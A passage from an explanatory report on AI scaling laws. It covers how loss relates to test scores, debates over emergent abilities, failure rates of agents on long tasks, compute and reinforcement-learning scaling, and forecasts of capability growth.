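| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 37% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the loss by less than half as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, but each step adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of getting the whole ten-token answer right. The hundred-token answer is almost never right until the accuracy per token passes 0.95.

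A model's errors on different tokens are not independent. If a model gets every token right in 90% of its ten-token answers and every token wrong in the rest, its accuracy per token is 0.9, but it gets 90% of whole answers right instead of the 35% that the formula gives (0.9^10). The formula shows why scores can rise steeply, but it can't replace measuring accuracy on whole answers.

### From loss to a test score

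Developers want to know how a planned model will do on downstream tasks, which are tests of what a model can do, such as answering exam questions. A common method has two steps:

1. Fit a scaling law to small models and use it to predict the planned model's loss.
2. Fit a second curve that relates loss to test score, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

The second curve is usually S-shaped. Models with a high loss can only guess, so their scores are flat. The scores then climb as the loss falls, and level off near the maximum. One formula for such a curve is:

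score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the maximum, L is the loss, L₀ is the loss halfway up the climb and k sets how steep the climb is. For an invented test with four options per question, a maximum of 100%, a midpoint of 2.0 nats and a k of 20, the formula gives:

| Loss (nats) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25% | 26% | 34% | 63% | 91% | 99% |

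The loss falls by 0.1 nats in every column, but the gain in score ranges from 1 to 29 points. A developer whose small models all had losses above 2.2 would see scores close to guessing and couldn't tell at what loss they would start to rise. Small errors in the predicted loss can also cause large errors in the predicted score. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.03 nats changes the predicted score by 11 points.

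The method works only if models with the same loss get similar scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked this with 12 English and Chinese tests in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and scored them at intervals during training. At the same loss, the three sizes got almost the same scores, so a small model after long training matched a large one after short training. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, showed the same relationship between loss and score. All the models shared the same training text, tokenizer and basic design.

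### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating the scores of smaller models is not enough to predict the ability. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Scores for LaMDA, a family of models from Google, rose at about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

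Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the design change they had proposed. Failure at one scale is therefore weak evidence that a larger model of the same kind will fail.

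*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of score creates most of the jumps. In its explanation, which the table of ten-token answers illustrates, the probability of each correct token rises smoothly with model size, but a score that counts only perfect answers rises suddenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in capability depend on how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, performance on longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly with size.

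Small tests can make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a correct ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance at arithmetic.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these claims used either a multiple-choice score or an exact match with the correct answer, both of which are all-or-nothing. LaMDA's jumps on the multiple-choice score disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper's formula assumes that tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false, but it says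 the approximation still gives curves of the right general shape.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought the choice of score was at most part of the explanation for sudden rises, because these also appeared on many classification tasks, where answers cannot be partly correct. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

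Du and colleagues found a case that is harder to attribute to scoring. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and two sets of mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2 nats. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option, which is not an all-or-nothing score, began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve it just by spreading its probability evenly over the options instead of guessing with confidence, so this is not clear evidence of knowledge.

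Some limits come from the network itself. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but not that they are common in practical tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training the same model from different random starting points produces two separate clusters of results.

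Schaeffer's explanation is convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. It is also useful for forecasting, because researchers can measure the probability of each correct digit in small models that can't yet get whole sums right. But the jump in perfect answers still matters in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use.

### How many tasks scale smoothly?

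Test performance may scale smoothly less often than the success of loss predictions suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of models trained on several text collections. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a smooth, predictable trend as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

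Lourie and colleagues counted 39% of tasks as predictable, meaning that scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. A task with a late, steep S-curve therefore counted as irregular even if larger models did much better on it. The result means that forecasters often can't rely on a straight line, but scaling may still help on the other 61% of tasks.

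Results on the same test can also vary between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public text collection. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a situation, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests question answering in a conversation, changing the text used to measure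 loss reversed which training collection looked better.

These problems are smaller when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same training text and the same loss had the same capabilities, even if their designs or tokenizers differed. The two-step method is therefore better suited to comparing model designs than to comparing collections of training text.

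*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports a way to improve the first step. The researchers fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, no reliable law appeared. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's loss accurately. Small models needed this much searching because far fewer of their settings came close to the best loss. Better tuning doesn't fix the second step, though, and the researchers warn that extending the curve compounds even small errors in the loss.

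### When one mistake ruins a long task

Small improvements matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose that a task is a chain of independent steps and that one mistake ruins it. With an accuracy of p per step, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length that a model completes half of the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half of the time |
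|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the task it can complete half the time ten times as long. When errors are rare, the length of that task in steps is almost exactly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. They are right about the tests, but the formula doesn't remove diminishing returns on compute. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the excess loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the error rate, and so doubling the task length, would take about 49 times the compute. Nobody has shown that the two fall in proportion. But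 if the error rate follows any power law in compute with an exponent below 1, task length grows more slowly than compute.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure how well models carry out a known plan when no planning or outside knowledge is needed. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without working through the problem first.

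All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models clearly lasted more turns before making a mistake. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing, but they did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

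At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model would have lasted 69 turns. But accuracy fell as the task went on, so the steps were not independent. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the earlier answers contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but they also got worse when those answers contained errors.

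Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models handle many more steps in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. Among models that reasoned, GPT-5 completed single-turn tasks of up to 2,176 steps at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results do not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training and in how long they reason.

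Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks allow several correct plans, and a worker can often notice a mistake and undo it. In such tasks, an error doesn't end the attempt, so the formula for chains of steps underestimates what a model can finish.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running programs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave agents 170 tasks in fields such as software and cybersecurity and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of this human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length:

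success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model resembles a chain of independent steps that each take a person the same time, with no chance to recover from an error.

Under the formula, an agent completes tasks 0.32 half-lives long 80% of the time. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes 59-minute tasks 50% of the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, and did not claim that the rate was exactly constant. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the tasks, reports that the lengths at 80% are 4 to 6 times shorter than those at 50%, whereas a constant rate would make them about 3 times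 shorter.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. He had seen fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower k means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The fitted values were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half of the time, the two versions give:

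| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

A falling failure rate implies more success on long tasks than a constant rate would, but it also means that only shorter tasks can be completed with high reliability. This result depends on the type of curve used. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution and gives a task length at 99% reliability that is about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that reliability at this level is deeply uncertain.

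Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that these curves can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%, whatever their length, and that neither risk ever changes. An agent would complete 75% of ten-minute tasks. Assuming a single constant failure rate, that result predicts 18% for one-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 30%. The overall failure rate appears to fall only because the tasks differ in difficulty. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

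Running each task several times helps test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it did, in Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a task would equal the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. Agents succeeded in both attempts more often than that, which suggests that the risk rises during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the 95% intervals excluded a constant or falling average risk. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

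This finding is tentative. It assumes that repeated runs are independent and that longer tasks are like shorter ones continued for more time, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing. The paper makes a stronger case that a falling curve across different tasks doesn't prove a falling risk within each one. Observing the same task at several lengths would be a more direct test.

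### Does economic value follow the score?

Economic value may grow faster or slower than any of these scores, because it depends on the length of the job and the cost of mistakes. If the steps are independent, increasing accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the success rate on a ten-step job from 90% to 99%. On a 500-step job, it raises the rate from 0.7% to 61%, which could make a useless agent useful.

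Sinha and colleagues suggest that an agent's value may depend on the length of the tasks it can complete, since employers often pay people for their time. If so, its value could keep growing quickly even when its accuracy per step barely improves. They did not measure this.

Failed attempts work against this. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a rough calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's constant failure rate with the cost of running a model. It finds that the cost of each success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labour grows only in proportion to it. For a task five times as long as the agent's half-life, a constant failure rate means an average of 32 attempts per success. With a k of 0.6 the average is only about 6, so the estimate depends heavily on the constant rate, which Ord has since stopped assuming. The cost also depends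 on how easily someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

Neither argument is based on a measurement of economic value, and the OpenAI revenue graphs that Ben West pointed to don't provide one. A direct test would compare the value of the work agents complete with the cost of running them, checking their results and fixing their mistakes.

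## What do the fits imply for forecasts of capability?

A scaling law relates loss to compute, so predicting when a model will reach a given loss also requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold every year, the corrected Chinchilla fit implies that the excess loss halves about every 2.4 years. Measured capabilities have improved much faster than this pace suggests, partly because developers have added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which these scaling laws don't describe.

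### From a law in compute to a law in time

When developers divide compute in the best way between parameters and text, the excess loss is proportional to C^−0.178. If compute multiplies by g every year, then after t years:

excess loss = starting excess loss × g^(−0.178t)

The excess loss therefore falls by the same percentage each year and halves every ln 2 / (0.178 × ln g) years. With g = 5, it falls by 25% a year and halves every 2.4 years. The table starts from the budget used for Gopher.

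| Year | Compute (operations) | Excess loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Fall over the year (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.118 | 1.935 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.089 | 1.906 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.066 | 1.884 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.050 | 1.867 | 0.017 |

Over the four years, compute grows 625-fold. The excess loss falls by about two thirds but the total loss by only 5%.

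Better algorithms can also lower the loss. Forecasters often multiply training compute by the gain from better algorithms and call the product effective compute. If each year's improvements let developers reach the same loss with a third of the compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the excess loss halves in 1.4 years. The next table shows what happens if compute grows more slowly.

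| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly fall in excess loss | Time to halve | Yearly fall with threefold algorithmic gain | Time to halve with this gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25% | 2.4 years | 38% | 1.4 years |
| 3 times | 18% | 3.5 years | 32% | 1.8 years |
| 2 times | 12% | 5.6 years | 27% | 2.2 years |
| None | 0% | never | 18% | 3.5 years |

### How well the inputs are known

Uncertainty in the exponent has little effect on how long it takes to halve the excess loss. Plausible fits imply that halving it requires 40 to 90 times as much compute, which would take 2.3 to 2.8 years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year.

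The growth of compute matters much more. Developers often keep the training compute of major models secret, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. But most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, and at that rate the excess loss would take about nine years to halve. The two rates differ because the largest models were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform competing models.

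The threefold gain from algorithms is an assumption, and using it means supposing that each improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. That would be correct if Liu and Gore are right that better methods lower only the coefficients. A threefold saving would then correspond to an 18% lower coefficient. But Chen and colleagues expect the advantage of the growing model they tested to increase with compute, so assuming a constant proportion would be wrong for a method like that. Better training text is even harder to express as effective compute, because changing the text can change the floor.

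### What measures of capability show

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024.

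The faster pace has continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 (90% interval 159 to 166). Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* page from September 2026 lists that model at 167.

To interpret these points, it helps to know how Epoch builds such a scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, a:

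chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Epoch fits these quantities to the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the Capabilities Index. A gain of 14 points is therefore 70% of the difference between these two models, and can't be read as a percentage of intelligence or of tasks.

Whether the trend is straight also depends on the scale. Replacing θ with e^θ and adjusting the formula to match would leave the predictions unchanged but turn a straight line over time into an exponential curve. On Epoch's scale, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor.

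Epoch tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Capabilities Index, the mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate.

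The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

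METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates models' time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. The estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

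METR plots this trend on a logarithmic vertical axis, so its straight line means exponential growth, unlike the lines on the charts Ord criticises, which have a logarithmic horizontal axis.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart therefore can't show whether the horizon has kept doubling at the same rate since then.

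The loss law alone can't explain these doubling times, which are far too short. If a model's error rate per step fell in proportion to its excess loss, its horizon would double each time the excess loss halved. That would take 2.4 years with compute growing fivefold a year, or 1.4 years with the algorithmic gain as well. METR's figures are between three and seven months. So the errors that matter on these tasks must have fallen much faster than the calculated excess loss. One reason may be that a small fall in average loss can include a large improvement on the few tokens that decide a task. Another may be that developers now train and run models in ways the loss law doesn't cover.

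### Why steady progress can hide diminishing returns

Suppose an index rises by 14 points every year, compute grows fivefold every year, and nothing else changes. If compute starts at 1 unit, it grows by 4 units in the first year, 20 in the second and 100 in the third. The index gains 14 points each time, so a unit of compute added in the third year raises it by a twenty-fifth as much as a unit added in the first.

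This progress is a straight line when plotted against time, but it flattens quickly when plotted against compute on a linear scale. It has stayed steady over time because developers have increased their spending on compute fast enough to make up for the falling return on each unit.

Extending the line into the future therefore assumes that the inputs will keep growing as before. If compute only doubled each year in this example, the index would rise by 6 points a year instead of 14, even with the same relation between compute and the index. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer answers have also raised the actual index, so its rise of 14 points a year does not measure the return on compute alone.

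### Training on rewards

The Chinchilla equation describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. A model trained this way often learns to reason at length before it answers, so it uses more compute per question.

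This stage used little compute at first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. The amount then grew quickly, and OpenAI used more than 10 times as much for o3 as for o1.

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how results improve with this kind of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems they had held back. Instead of a power law, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

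pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They found this curve more stable to fit than a power law. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000.

The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some other popular changes mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a method's early results can understate its eventual performance. Repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the fitted ceiling.

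A larger model also helped. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and developers can change all three.

A ceiling is also hard to predict from early results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the early results with an average R² above 0.99. An invented example shows how this can happen. An S-shaped curve that starts at 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2, has the same values at 2,000 and 4,000 hours as the log-linear curve drawn through those two points.

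| GPU-hours | Pass rate, saturating curve | Pass rate, log-linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| 3,000 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| 4,000 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| 16,000 | 0.599 | 0.704 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.807 |

Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated them. Predictions were reliable on mathematics tests but less reliable on coding and planning tests. Doubling the compute is a short test, and neither result shows what happens at 10 or 100 times the compute.

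### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that developers typically need 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more compute for answering. His main evidence is the pair of o1 charts described earlier. Increasing the compute for answering roughly a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain requires about twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

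Part of the reason may be that a model learns little from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that in pre-training, every token of text provides something to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and in Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up a model could write about 14,000 tokens before receiving it. Ord estimates that this reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The training can still be worthwhile, because one bit about how to solve hard problems may be worth more than many bits about the wording of web pages.

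When developers used very little reinforcement learning, they could scale it up without adding much to total training compute. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, using 10 times more raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concludes that further large increases will soon be impractical and that most future gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

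Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with more effort, using extra compute to answer often seems more efficient than doing extra reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer answers well. But it considers the factor of 10,000 poorly supported, because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis.

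The factor is very sensitive to the slopes. If the line for reinforcement learning were as steep as the one for answering, the factor would be 100 instead of 10,000. Epoch points out that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a widely used older one. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so they can't be used to correct the factor, but they show that a better method could change it greatly.

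Epoch also objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

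Epoch warns that this trend could slow and may partly reflect small models that do well on tests but are less reliable elsewhere. The trend also concerns old capabilities, and the newest ones can remain expensive even if each becomes cheap later. Both sides may therefore be right about different models.

### The case of GPT-5

A forecast based only on training compute can go badly wrong, as it would have for GPT-5. Earlier models in the series had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks it likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Capabilities Index.

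In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. It estimates that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million on those stages with the older techniques. Epoch says the estimate is rough and based on limited data. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the model, which matters because a reasoning model usually writes more before it answers.

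OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch suggests this would have taken too many experiments and too much time when competitors were catching up. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the gains from increasing a very small part of the budget could not last much longer than a year.

All of this is consistent with the loss law still holding. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted or better. The comparison is loose because Llama and GPT-4.5 differ in many ways besides compute, but it fits Epoch's explanation that developers moved their spending because something else offered a better return, not because pre-training had stopped working.

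### Limits on power, chips, data and money

Fivefold yearly growth in training compute can't continue indefinitely. According to titles listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in January 2026, the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. If a training run's compute grows fivefold a year and its length stays the same, its share of that capacity rises by about half each year. The same listing compares the power capacity of the world's AI systems to the peak power use of New York State.

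Money tightly limits how much training compute can grow. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million, by Epoch's estimate. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there and the cost per operation stayed the same, a training run would cost $1.6 trillion after five years. If the cost per operation fell by 30% a year, the run would cost about $260 billion. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, or 1.8 times.

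Text is also limited. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, if compute grows fivefold each year, training requires about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, or about ten times as many after three years. Reinforcement learning requires large numbers of suitable problems with reliable ways to score the answers, and these are also in short supply.

In a report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each of the limits on compute, power and data by then. Google DeepMind, which develops AI models itself, commissioned the report. Even if growth can continue until 2030, companies may not choose to pay for it.

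### If AI does the research

All these calculations assume a fixed rate of algorithmic improvement. AI systems that do AI research could raise that rate, and the better algorithms could then produce AI systems that are better at research. If compute grew fivefold a year and the yearly gain from algorithms rose from threefold to tenfold, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year. Under the compute law, the excess loss would then halve every year instead of every 1.4 years. For it to halve every six months, effective compute would have to grow about 2,400-fold a year.

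If the exponent stays the same, faster research would therefore reduce the excess loss less than one might expect. Research could also produce something the law doesn't describe, such as a method with a larger exponent or better post-training. GPT-5 is an example of how much post-training can matter.

More research effort may not bring proportionally more discoveries, because researchers must test their ideas on limited compute. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to answering users. If experiments are the bottleneck, a large number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips.

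The evidence on how far AI research has been automated is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, and people still supervised the work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

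### Four forecasts and what they rest on

Forecasters disagree partly because they predict different things and start from different evidence. In the forum discussion that Tremlett and Ord opened in February 2026, Ord expected little slowing that year but "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks extra compute will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it does now, but will remain important. His reasons are that good text for pre-training is running short, that reinforcement learning could grow only about a hundredfold more, and that longer reasoning makes models expensive to use. He allows that a new way of using compute could take over, as has happened before.

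AI Futures, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, in mid-2027. A model with that horizon would succeed at half of METR's kind of tasks of that length, but would not necessarily perform reliably in an ordinary job.

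In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a much more demanding question, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

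| Forecaster | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
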